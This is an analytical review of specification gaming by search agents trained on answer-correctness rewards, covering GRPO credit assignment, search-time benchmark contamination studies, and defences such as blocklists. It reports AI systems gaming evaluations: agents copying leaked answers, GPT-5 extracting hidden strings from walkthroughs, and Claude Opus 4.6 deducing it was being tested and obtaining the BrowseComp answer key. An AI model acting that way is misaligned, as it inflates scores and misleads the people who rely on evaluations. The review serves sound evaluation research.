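# Specification gaming by search agents trained on answer-correctness rewards

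## What does an answer-correctness reward measure, and what counts as gaming it?

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides when it has enough to answer. Developers build search agents because a language model alone has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date, and models often make up plausible answers where it has gaps. An older remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, typically runs one search on the user's question and gives the results to the model. A search agent can search again and use its first results to decide what to look for next.

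Many of these agents learn to search by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. Often the score depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, which makes it an answer-correctness reward, also called an outcome reward. Most of the worry about shortcuts in search agents arises because this reward does not measure what the agent did before answering.

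### The search loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a training design that many later projects build on. The model first writes out some reasoning. If it lacks information, it writes a query between two markers. When the software around the model detects the closing marker, it pauses generation and sends the query to a retriever, which ranks documents for that query. The software then adds the top three passages to the text, and the model continues reasoning before writing another query or a final answer. If the model writes something that is neither a valid query nor an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence about rethinking. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit, which is four by default. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

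In one trajectory that Jin and colleagues print, the agent is asked for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born. This is a multi-hop question, one that needs several linked facts, each found with the help of the one before. The agent first searched for the fragrance, and the top passage named Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. After a third search, on the location of McComb, it answered "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference answer. A comparison model, trained similarly but without a search tool, wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

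Jin and colleagues read the third search as self-verification. That seems generous, since just before searching the agent wrote that it still had to find the city and state, which it had just read. Either way, the extra search didn't affect the score. The trajectory earned full marks, and would have earned them with no searches at all if the model had happened to write the right town.

### How the training works

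During training, the software has the model attempt a question with a known answer, often several times with enough randomness that the attempts differ, and scores each final answer. Jin and colleagues use exact match, which gives 1 if the answer string equals the reference string and 0 otherwise. Developers usually standardise both strings first, for instance by lower-casing them and removing punctuation, as in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which also accepts a match with any answer on a list. Other developers use a second language model to compare the answers, since it can recognise a paraphrase. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge model and also gives 0 to any attempt that breaks the required format or exceeds its limit on text or tool calls.

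A trajectory mixes words that the model wrote with words that the retriever supplied. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved words out of the training update, so the model still reads the passages but is not trained to reproduce them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this exclusion raised average accuracy across seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%. Because of the exclusion, the reward can shape only the model's reasoning, its queries, its decision to stop and its answer.

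The method works by its own measure, scoring 43.1% compared with 30.4% for the same family of model with single-round retrieval and 27.6% for a model trained with reinforcement learning but no search tool. The model also searched more as training went on, although it was given no worked examples of good searching. *ReSearch* (2025) took the same approach, again without any supervised examples of reasoning steps, and *DeepDiver* (2025) applied it to search on the open web. Training on answer-correctness rewards therefore does teach models to search, but what else it teaches them is an open question.

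### Why developers like short answers

Search agents are trained with string comparison mainly because it needs little human labor and almost no compute. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, point out that the older alternative, training on human-annotated trajectories, is hard to scale because people have to write out the intermediate steps. Search-R1's standard settings, a batch size of 512 over 500 steps, produce about a quarter of a million responses to grade. Search-R1 also avoids a neural reward model, a network that learns to grade responses, partly because training one takes extra compute and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

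This preference also shapes the training questions. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual method for generating synthetic questions, which starts from a graph of linked entities, follows a path through several of them and obscures the details along the way. The answer is often the name of a single entity, so software can check it in a fraction of a second even when the question takes dozens of steps to solve.

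Research on search agents often uses three datasets of this kind. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) provides about 113,000 question-and-answer pairs that require combining information from several Wikipedia documents, and it marks the sentences that support each answer. Search-R1 was trained partly on HotpotQA, but its reward used only the answers.

BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 human-written questions designed to be hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's creators confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve the questions.

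*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes 830 of the BrowseComp questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so every agent searches the same material. The collection includes both human-verified supporting pages and distracting pages.

The fixed collection also shows how much an accuracy score depends on the search engine. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search engine that matches words, it answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. With one that compares learned numerical representations of meaning, the same model reached 70.1% and made slightly fewer searches. Answer accuracy therefore measures the agent and its search engine together, so a better search engine can raise the score even if the agent hasn't improved.

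### Where the score and the search come apart

Exact-match scoring can penalize a sound search. One question in *Search-R1* asks for the title of the band Weezer's debut album. The agent ran one search and found a passage stating that the self-titled debut is often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer", but the reference answer was "The Blue Album", so it scored 0. Jin and colleagues classify this as a failure to break the problem into parts. However, the agent found the information it needed, and its answer is arguably correct and might well have been accepted by a judge model.

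The opposite error is harder to see because the attempt receives full reward. For another question, the agent had to determine which of two baseball executives, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II, was older. It found that Henry was born in 1949. Two of its searches returned a passage on Hoyer's career, but the portion that Jin and colleagues print contains no birth date either time. The agent still wrote that it had found out that Hoyer was born on 7 December 1973, and it correctly answered that Henry was older. Jin and colleagues print only one shortened passage per search, so the date may have appeared elsewhere in the results, or it may equally have come from the model's memory. The reward is 1 in either case, and they list the attempt among their successes.

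A judge model that sees only the final answer would fix the Weezer case but not the Hoyer case. Better grading makes the reward a more accurate measure of correctness, but it adds no information about how the agent reached the answer.

### Four attempts at one question

How this plays out in training depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates. Search-R1 uses an older method by default, but its developers also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now common in this field. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. The model makes a group of attempts at one question (five in the Search-R1 experiments) and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage:

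advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. With an answer-correctness reward, every word the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. In the fragrance example, the redundant third search would receive as much credit as the query that identified the singer.

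Consider an illustrative group of four attempts at a hard multi-hop question.

| What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Found each linked fact in turn and answered from the evidence | 1 | +0.58 |
| Guessed an answer from memory and ran one search, which happened to confirm it | 1 | +0.58 |
| Copied the answer from a leaked test file | 1 | +0.58 |
| Searched carefully, did not find enough evidence and gave no answer | 0 | −1.73 |

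The mean reward is 0.75. Three attempts are 0.25 above it and one is 0.75 below, so the population standard deviation is about 0.433. Dividing 0.25 and −0.75 by 0.433 gives the values in the last column. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on which convention a developer picks. Using the sample standard deviation instead would give +0.5 and −1.5, but the pattern is the same.

The algorithm therefore reinforces three quite different pieces of work equally, because their rewards are the same. It discourages the careful search that ended without an answer three times as strongly. A confident wrong answer would also have scored 0, so an agent short of evidence loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point.

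The figures change with the difficulty of the question. If only one attempt in four succeeds, that attempt gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. So when a question is so hard that only the copied answer is right, copying gets its largest boost and the three honest searches become less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. If all the attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

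Limited budgets add a second pressure, because training more often reinforces whichever method succeeds more often within the budget. Suppose that half of a very large group of attempts work through the evidence, and that 40% of these reach the right answer before the budget runs out. The other half guess first and check afterwards, and 60% of these succeed. The overall success rate is 50%, so a success receives +1 and a failure −1. Working through the evidence then averages −0.2 and guessing first averages +0.2. The signs would swap if the slower method succeeded more often, and a larger budget might be enough to make that happen.

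These invented numbers show only what the reward permits. Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the model happens to use it during training and gets rewarded. Search-R1 trained with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is unlikely to contain a leaked test file, but an agent that trains on the live web could find one. An agent can guess no matter which documents it searches, though guesses often fail. In one printed attempt, the agent included the director Sam Peckinpah's name in a query, although none of the printed passages mentioned him, and then gave his name as the answer. The reference answer was Louis King, so the attempt scored 0.

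An alternative is a process reward, which also scores steps before the answer, such as queries, evidence or citations. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version for mathematics in which a second model graded each reasoning step, and it did better than grading the answer alone. But a grader in mathematics can see the whole argument, whereas someone grading a search step has to decide what makes a good query before knowing what it will return.

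### What counts as gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues give the standard definition of specification gaming in *Specification gaming* (2020): behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. Their example is a student who earns a reward for good homework by copying another student's answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a close variant, in which a model takes undesired actions that score highly.

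Both definitions depend on what the designers wanted, which is not fully settled for search agents. For Zhang and colleagues, the ideal trajectory identifies every intermediate entity in the question, supports each link with a cited page and connects the links to the final answer. By that standard, both the guess with one confirming search and the copied answer are gaming. The instructions in Search-R1 are looser. The model can search if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and it can answer directly if it needs nothing further. Under those instructions, an answer from memory breaks no rule, and a guess followed by one check could seem reasonably efficient. The case for gaming is much stronger for the copied test answer than for the guess, because a test no longer measures whether an agent can find things out if the agent can look up the test's answers.

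"The agent gamed the benchmark" can refer to four different situations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Gaming can refer to a habit that training has strengthened, meaning that the agent does something more often after training because it was rewarded for it. Establishing this requires comparing the same model before and after training, or two copies trained under different conditions, because a single trajectory can't show what training changed. For example, when Jin and colleagues, in their later study, replaced the search engine with one that returned random noise, the agent learned to avoid searching altogether, which was a reasonable habit in that setting. The 2026 study of reasoning models makes a comparison closer to the subject of this report. It reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%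 in four pairs of open models, though the same may not hold for training on search.

A trajectory can show that an agent took a shortcut at test time. For example, its search queries may show that it identified the benchmark and looked for the answer file. But the trajectory does not show what caused this behaviour. The cause could be the reward, text in the model's earlier training data, the wording of the prompt, or reasoning during the task.

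An agent can find a leaked answer by accident when it makes an ordinary search about the subject of a question and the search engine returns a page containing both the question and its answer. This makes the score too high and is a problem with the benchmark, but the agent took no shortcut by reading a page its search returned. To distinguish this from a deliberate shortcut, an investigator has to check what the agent searched for before it reached the page and what it did next.

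Lack of skill is easy to mistake for gaming, because it also produces trajectories that look nothing like research. Wang and colleagues trained agents with exact match as the only reward and checked their trajectories for three faults: answering without any search, repeating an identical query, and issuing a malformed or empty one. About 23% of the 3-billion-parameter agent's trajectories had at least one fault. These ended in a correct answer 19.8% of the time, against 52.0% for the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 17.4% and 56.9%. Some of that gap may reflect harder questions, on which an agent is more likely both to repeat itself and to fail. Even so, a shortcut should raise the score, and repeating a query word for word doesn't. Answering without a search is less clear-cut, because it saves effort without lowering the score when the model's memory is right, but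 when its memory is wrong, the model has failed to notice that it needed to search.

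## How often do search agents use benchmark answers found online, and do they look for them?

Copying a test answer from the web is the easiest shortcut to count, because an agent's log lists the pages its searches returned. Researchers call it search-time contamination when an agent taking a test retrieves material derived from that test, such as its questions or answers. A model may also have memorised test answers during training, which is an older problem. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training and testing open search agents, calls the memorised answers internal leakage and the retrieved ones external leakage.

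Any agent with a search tool might find the answers to a public test, but *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that this opportunity isn't evidence that the agent retrieved anything. Most published figures are about retrieval, which doesn't show that the agent used what it found or had been looking for it.

### Test answers on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, made the first measurement of how often search agents use benchmark answers found online. They tested three agents sold by the search company Perplexity (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on three public benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred fields; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level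 science questions. The benchmarks' creators wanted to measure knowledge and reasoning, and had not designed them for agents that can search.

Han and colleagues logged the address of every page an agent retrieved. A short program flagged an attempt if any address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the benchmark. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets and models. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA there are behind an access form, but other users had uploaded open copies that included the answers.

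The program flagged between 3.36% and 3.44% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, depending on the agent, and about 1% on SimpleQA. On GPQA, which each agent took four times, it flagged between 1.90% and 4.15% of attempts. The study's headline figure of roughly 3% therefore describes Humanity's Last Exam best.

The check is crude, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. It misses every leak on other sites. As printed, it is also case-sensitive, so it would miss a copy named "HLE" unless they had first converted the addresses to lowercase. It would also flag a Hugging Face page about athletes, because that word contains "hle". The rate comes from one company's search service in the spring of 2025. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

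Search agents scored higher on the Humanity's Last Exam questions for which they had retrieved a leaked copy. Sonar Pro did over 10 percentage points better on these questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research over 20 points better. These questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%. They had selected the questions by what the agent retrieved, not by whether it answered correctly, so the drop is unlikely to be due to lucky answers in the first run. This is fairly good evidence that the agents got some questions right because they had found the leaked answers.

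The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. Han and colleagues plot the drop as a difference in accuracy, so they probably mean percentage points. A 15-point drop on the 3.4% of questions that were contaminated lowers the total score by about half a point. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, later cited the result in *Background* (2025), a post on models that cheat in evaluations. The post reports a fall of about 15% in performance but omits that this applied only to the contaminated questions, which makes the problem look about thirty times larger.

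The half-point figure may still be too low because it covers only one website. In another run, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. Copies of a benchmark, and papers and blog posts about it, appear after its release, so leaks on other sites could explain part of the drop. But the date filter also removes legitimate new sources, and it relied on page dates that are sometimes missing. GPQA scores changed little under any of the restrictions, even with search turned off, so the models seem able to answer most of its questions without searching.

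### Leaked answers in medical tests

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for benchmark leaks across the whole web. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent from Alibaba, where several of them work. They gave it 6,803 mostly multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks in medicine, biology and chemistry, and sorted what it retrieved into three grades of leakage.

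The mildest grade is benchmark metadata leakage, in which a search returns a web address that looks connected to a benchmark. Wang and colleagues detect it by matching addresses against a list of patterns. In question-context leakage, a page contains the wording of the question or very specific context, such as the article the question came from, but not the answer. They detect this by measuring the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share. The most serious grade is explicit answer leakage, in which a page contains both the question and its correct answer. They detect this with a judge model instructed to reject pages that only contain a similar question or help someone work out the answer.

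The percentages below follow from the counts that Wang and colleagues publish.

| Benchmark | Questions | Search returned a suspicious address | Agent retrieved the question with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% |
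| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% |

The suspicious addresses are weak evidence that the agent looked for benchmark answers or used them. The patterns used to flag addresses include the words "test", "quiz" and "question", so a page about a blood test could match, and they include everything on the code-hosting site GitHub. Wang and colleagues treat a match as a sign that the agent was trying to find the dataset, but they checked the addresses that the search engine returned, not the queries that the agent wrote. Medical exam questions describe a patient's symptoms, and an honest search on those symptoms may well bring up exam-preparation sites. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent was less accurate on questions with a suspicious address than on those without one.

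The explicit leaks are better established. On MedQA, human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the cases the judge model flagged. On part of Medbullets, they confirmed every flagged case, but the judge had missed about one in six real cases. MedMCQA had an unusually high leak rate, at nearly a quarter of its questions. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums have copied such questions for years.

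Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated performance by up to 4 percentage points, a figure that comes from the 149 Humanity's Last Exam questions. The agent answered 24.83% of all 149 correctly and 20.78% of the 77 for which no suspicious web address came up. The difference is 4.05 points, or about a fifth of the lower score. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and nobody reran the contaminated ones with the leaks removed. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, and got all three right. Had it got them wrong, its score would have been 22.8%, so explicit leaks can account for at most 2 of the 4 points. The rest could easily be chance, because each group has so few questions.

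Inflation might be easier to find on MedMCQA, where the 4% figure could be too low. The agent answered 481 of the 507 leaked questions correctly. With search switched off, it answered 72.47% of the whole benchmark correctly, and at that rate it would have got about 367 of the 507. The extra 114 correct answers would add 5.4 points to its score on the full benchmark. This estimate is rough because the leaked questions may differ in difficulty from the others. The true effect is probably smaller, since an agent without the leak could still have searched the rest of the web.

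A high rate of leakage can also have almost no effect on the score. Wang and colleagues gave 100 MedQA questions to Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, and found that for 60 of them it had visited a page containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it had little room to improve by finding answers online.

Search agents that come across a benchmark answer generally use it. Wang and colleagues tracked the answer that Tongyi Deep Research favored at each step. On MedMCQA, that answer was right 19% of the time at the step where a leak appeared and 79% of the time at the next step. Part of the rise occurred because they counted steps with no stated answer as wrong, but suspicious web addresses alone produced no such jump. In one trajectory they print, the agent found the question on Chegg, a homework-help site, dropped its own reasoning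 and adopted the site's answer. In a similar case from Han and colleagues, Sonar Deep Research compared its own calculation with the label in a leaked dataset and chose the label.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes a cleaner way to measure how much an agent depends on answers it finds. An evaluator gives the agent the correct answer in one run and a comparable wrong answer in another, then checks whether the score rises only with the correct one. An agent that copies the answer will fail when it is wrong, but one that uses the page as one of several sources may notice the error.

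### Do agents look for the answers?

Neither of the two studies shows agents deliberately looking for test answers, but one result suggests they might. On four of the medical benchmarks, once Wang and colleagues' agent had retrieved the text of a question, it became between 2.5 and 6.7 times as likely to retrieve the explicit answer at any later step. The agent may have recognised the question and searched for its answer, or sites that carry exam questions may tend to have the answers on linked pages. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reading the agent's queries.

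CAISI has also looked for cheating in agent transcripts, though from tests of hacking and programming. In an article for the agency, Hamin and Edelman (2025) define evaluation cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluation is meant to measure and how it works in practice. One form is solution contamination, in which an agent gets information that reveals the solution and that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search old evaluation logs for such cases, and people checked each success it found.

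One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from past hacking competitions in which the contestant must recover a hidden string of text. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards. CAISI found three attempts in which OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded by using such material online, and one by an earlier OpenAI model, o3. In one published transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough and searched it for text in the format that the hidden strings share, so it was probably looking for the answer rather than background information. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

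Hamin and Edelman found these successes in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs, and call the figures lower bounds because the tool may have missed some. Failed attempts at unintended solutions were much more common, according to CAISI, but most of the ones it describes did not involve searching. For instance, all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and none of the guesses worked.

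CAISI defines "cheating" by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. In some cases there was no rule to break. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) acknowledges that CAISI's Cybench instructions had not told models that they couldn't look up walkthroughs. Whether a model knowingly broke a rule doesn't affect the validity of its score, but it matters a good deal for judging what the model is disposed to do.

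### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

The best-documented case of a search agent seeking out test answers involves BrowseComp, the test of 1,266 hard-to-find facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported scores of 83.97% for an agent working alone and 86.81% for a setup in which a coordinating agent assigns the research to several others. Anthropic revised both scores in March 2026, after an improved check of the logs found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. There were 3 such answers in the single-agent run (0.24% of the questions) and 11 in the multi-agent run (0.87%).

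Both scores fell by 0.24 points, the single-agent score to 83.73% and the multi-agent score to 86.57%. Anthropic marked the three single-agent answers wrong without rerunning the questions, but it reran the eleven multi-agent questions with the leaks blocked, and the model got eight right. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered the multi-agent score to about 85.9%. The rerun suggests that on most of these questions the leak saved the model some work but wasn't necessary for the answer.

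The multi-agent setup had the higher rate, but the counts are too small for a strong comparison. If both setups had the same underlying rate, 14 cases would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. If the difference is real, it could be because more agents make more searches and so find more leaks.

Nine of the eleven cases were ordinary leaks, but the other two made the episode widely known. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* (2026), a press report on Anthropic's account, describes how the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the test and obtained the answer key. In one case, it had already made hundreds of failed searches in twelve languages and processed around 30 million tokens, the word-sized pieces in which language models handle text. The question was so oddly specific that the model's reasoning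 turned to whether it came from a benchmark. The model checked and ruled out another benchmark, GAIA, before settling on BrowseComp. After obtaining the key, it confirmed the answer with a normal web search in one case and submitted it directly in the other.

The Decoder gives 0.87% and 0.24% as the rates for these test-aware cases. That must be a mistake, because 0.87% of 1,266 is eleven, the total number of flagged answers in the multi-agent run. The two successes are 0.16% of 1,266.

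The Decoder reports that in 16 further cases the model tried to get the answer key but failed for technical reasons. With the two successes, that makes 18 attempts, or 1.4% of the questions, which Anthropic takes as a sign of a reproducible pattern. In four cases, the model searched for the benchmark instead of researching the question and never gave a usable answer. If this happened with a real user, the agent would have stopped working on a difficult question because it mistook it for an exam.

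According to The Decoder, Anthropic does not regard the behavior as an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. It does think the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to complete a long and difficult task. Its argument seems right about disobedience, since the model broke no instruction. But a model can game a specification without breaking an instruction, and Anthropic treated these answers as unintended when it made its corrections.

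A more general objection is that none of this is gaming, because, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) observes, looking things up is part of the ability being tested on the live web. A person who needed an obscure fact and found it in a published list of questions and answers would have done nothing wrong. The objection has some force for the nine ordinary leaks, where the model may have found the answer on a page that any searcher could have reached. It is much weaker for the other two, because users want search agents to answer questions for which no one has compiled a key, and skill at finding a key doesn't help with those.

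### Traces that earlier agents leave

Repeated testing can create new leaks without anyone uploading a dataset. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a short commentary on Anthropic's account, points out that some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page. When agents repeatedly work on the same benchmark, fragments of their searches collect in the addresses of these pages, where later agents may find them. The commentary compares this to the way ants coordinate by leaving scent trails.

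Such a page may hold an earlier agent's unverified hypothesis, which poses a different hazard from a leaked dataset because it can be wrong. If several agents made the same wrong guess, a later one might find several pages that appear to support that guess independently. It is unclear how often such pages influence agents. One form of leakage that *Glasseek* illustrates is access to previous agents' solution traces, which would give a later agent far more information than a stray query.

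Han and colleagues warn that sharing an agent's search logs can spread benchmark material beyond its original source. They still recommend that developers release complete trajectories so that others can check them for contamination, and they released their own. As a compromise, CAISI suggests sharing the logs of a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

### Blocklists and their gaps

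The usual defence is a blocklist of web addresses that the agent's tools cannot open. Anthropic publishes the one it used to test Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. It has 27 patterns, and the software rejects any address containing one, both when searching and when opening pages. Some patterns cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero. Others cover individual items: a post on X, a discussion on Hacker News, a document on Scribd and a couple of Medium articles.

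Someone adds a page like these to the blocklist after discovering that it gives away an answer, so the list always lags behind the leaks. Choosing what to block also requires a judgment about what the agent can do without. Anthropic's list leaves GitHub open, although Wang and colleagues count it among the common hosts of test data. Blocking GitHub would stop some leaks but also cut the agent off from a great deal of legitimate technical material.

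In addition to using the list, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript from the Humanity's Last Exam run and flag those in which the agent seemed to have found an answer in a source discussing the exam. People then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. An improved version of this check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. CAISI found that its own reviewing models became more reliable when it told them the intended solution to each task, because they could then recognise a success achieved another way.

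Benchmark creators' safeguards also have gaps. Many benchmarks include a canary string, a distinctive line of text that lets developers filter the benchmark out of their training data, but Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA from which third parties had removed the string. Access forms can fail too, because anyone who has gained access can upload an open copy.

An evaluator can go further and permit only approved sites, or none. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and its cyber tests allow only software installation and a short list of approved domains. This works because most of these tasks don't require the web. Web research tests can't go offline in the same way, but they can use a fixed collection of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does.

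Restricting an agent to a curated collection prevents leaks only if the benchmark was not built from that collection. When Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources, it retrieved no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. They then tested it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers that Valyu can search. They found leaks on most of these questions, although they report the rate as 78% in one place and as 65 out of 100 in another. It is debatable whether these count as leaks, because PubMedQA asks what a study found, and an agent that finds the study has arguably done what a medical researcher would want.

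Other remedies are to keep the questions private or to write new ones after the model's training. *Glasseek* notes that filtering web pages does nothing about answers a model has memorised. Filters also assume that the agent stays within the limits of the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) therefore ranks such cases by the boundary the agent crosses, with retrieval from the open web between finding answers left in the test environment and breaking out of it. OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but during a cyber evaluation. The evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scoring, not to steal answers.

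### Did training teach them this?

These studies all tested models that had finished training. They show that search agents use leaked answers when they come across them and that at least one model has gone looking for an answer key, but they don't show why, because none of them observed an agent during training or compared agents trained on different rewards.

In the medical study, Wang and colleagues tested both Tongyi Deep Research and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the open model it was trained from. They used the original model only as a baseline for what it knew before it became a search agent, so their results can't show whether it would have treated leaked answers differently from Tongyi Deep Research.

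Only o3 and GPT-5 solved Cybench tasks using solutions from the web, and CAISI describes them as more recent and more capable than the other models it examined. CAISI raises the possibility that models learn such strategies during training. But newer models are also better at using tools, and an agent has to be fairly competent to find a walkthrough and extract the right string from it. The four successes fit either explanation and are too few to show which is right.

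For Claude Opus 4.6, several other causes are plausible. The model could have learned the names of benchmarks from ordinary text about AI, and its instructions put no limits on the search. In the case with hundreds of failed searches, it turned to the answer key only after the normal approach had failed, which a capable problem-solver might do without ever having been rewarded for it. The 18 similar attempts suggest a stable tendency in this model, but that could come from any stage of its training. In its summary of that training, Anthropic mentions reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback but does not say how it rewarded search.

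An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would train versions of one model on different rewards, let them search a closed copy of the web that contains a planted answer key, and count how often each version searches for the key. Some of the planted answers should be wrong, as in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, so that the researchers can tell copying from research that reaches the same answer. They would also need to test the original model under the same conditions, because it may already look for the key before any training on search.

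## Do search agents discover answers or confirm their own guesses?

Leaked answers are rare on most benchmarks, but an agent can guess the answer to any question and then run one search to check it. A search is confirmatory when the agent uses it to find support for an answer it already has. If agents mostly search this way, a high score on a search benchmark largely reflects what the model remembers, and the same model may do much worse on questions whose answers it doesn't remember.

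### One question searched in two ways

In one question from BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, the agent must name the official bird of an unnamed state. The clues include the fifth-tallest capitol building, population growth of 2.1%, the year the governor married and a border with a region of a neighboring country. The state is Idaho and the answer is the mountain bluebird.

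An agent could start with a query that uses only the question's clues, such as "fifth tallest state capitol building". The agent doesn't need an answer in mind, and the results may include a state it had not considered. Or it could start with "Idaho governor wedding year", which tests a guess, since the question never mentions Idaho. This is quick if the guess is right, but otherwise the results will mostly be about the wrong state.

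*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes how two agents handled this question. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states and capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, against the clues and arrived at Idaho after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 misread the border clue as allowing a foreign answer and committed to Uttarakhand, in India. It then explained away every remaining clue and answered "Himalayan monal" after 38 searches.

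Both agents considered places not named in the question, so both were guessing. Kimi K2.6 dropped its guesses when the clues didn't fit, while GLM 5.1 kept its guess and reinterpreted the clues. An investigator can't see this difference in a single query, because "Uttarakhand state bird" would look the same whether or not the agent was ready to abandon Uttarakhand. The investigator has to check what the agent does after the results come back.

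### Answering with no search tool

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to find out how much of an agent's success comes from memory. It uses the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for drawing hypotheses from parametric knowledge and using retrieval mainly to confirm them. The paper reports three diagnostics on existing benchmarks, then introduces a new benchmark on which memory should help little.

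The first diagnostic measures closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with all tools removed. The team gave each of six models four tries at each question and counted the question as correct if any try was right. Across four benchmarks, the scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score on BrowseComp, 44.5%. It reached 73.0% by the same measure with search tools, so it scored about three-fifths as high without them. DeepSeek V4 Pro depended much more on search, rising from 20.4% to 69.8%.

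These results are striking for a benchmark whose creators had checked that early-2025 models could not solve it, but 44.5% is an outlier. On BrowseComp-Plus, MiniMax M2.5 again scored 44.5%, while five other models scored between 19.7% and 25.5%. Counting a question as correct if any of four tries is right also raises the figure. If MiniMax M2.5 got each of its correct questions right in only one try, its average accuracy per try would be about 11%.

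MiniMax M2.5's strong result is also hard to explain, since it is the smallest of the open models tested. Some of the gap may come from differences in the closed-book setups, because reasoning was switched off for DeepSeek V4 Pro but left uncontrolled for MiniMax M2.5. MiniMax M2.5 may also have seen test material in training. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that broad knowledge can solve even uncontaminated questions, which is plausible, but a closed-book test can't distinguish broad knowledge from a memorised answer.

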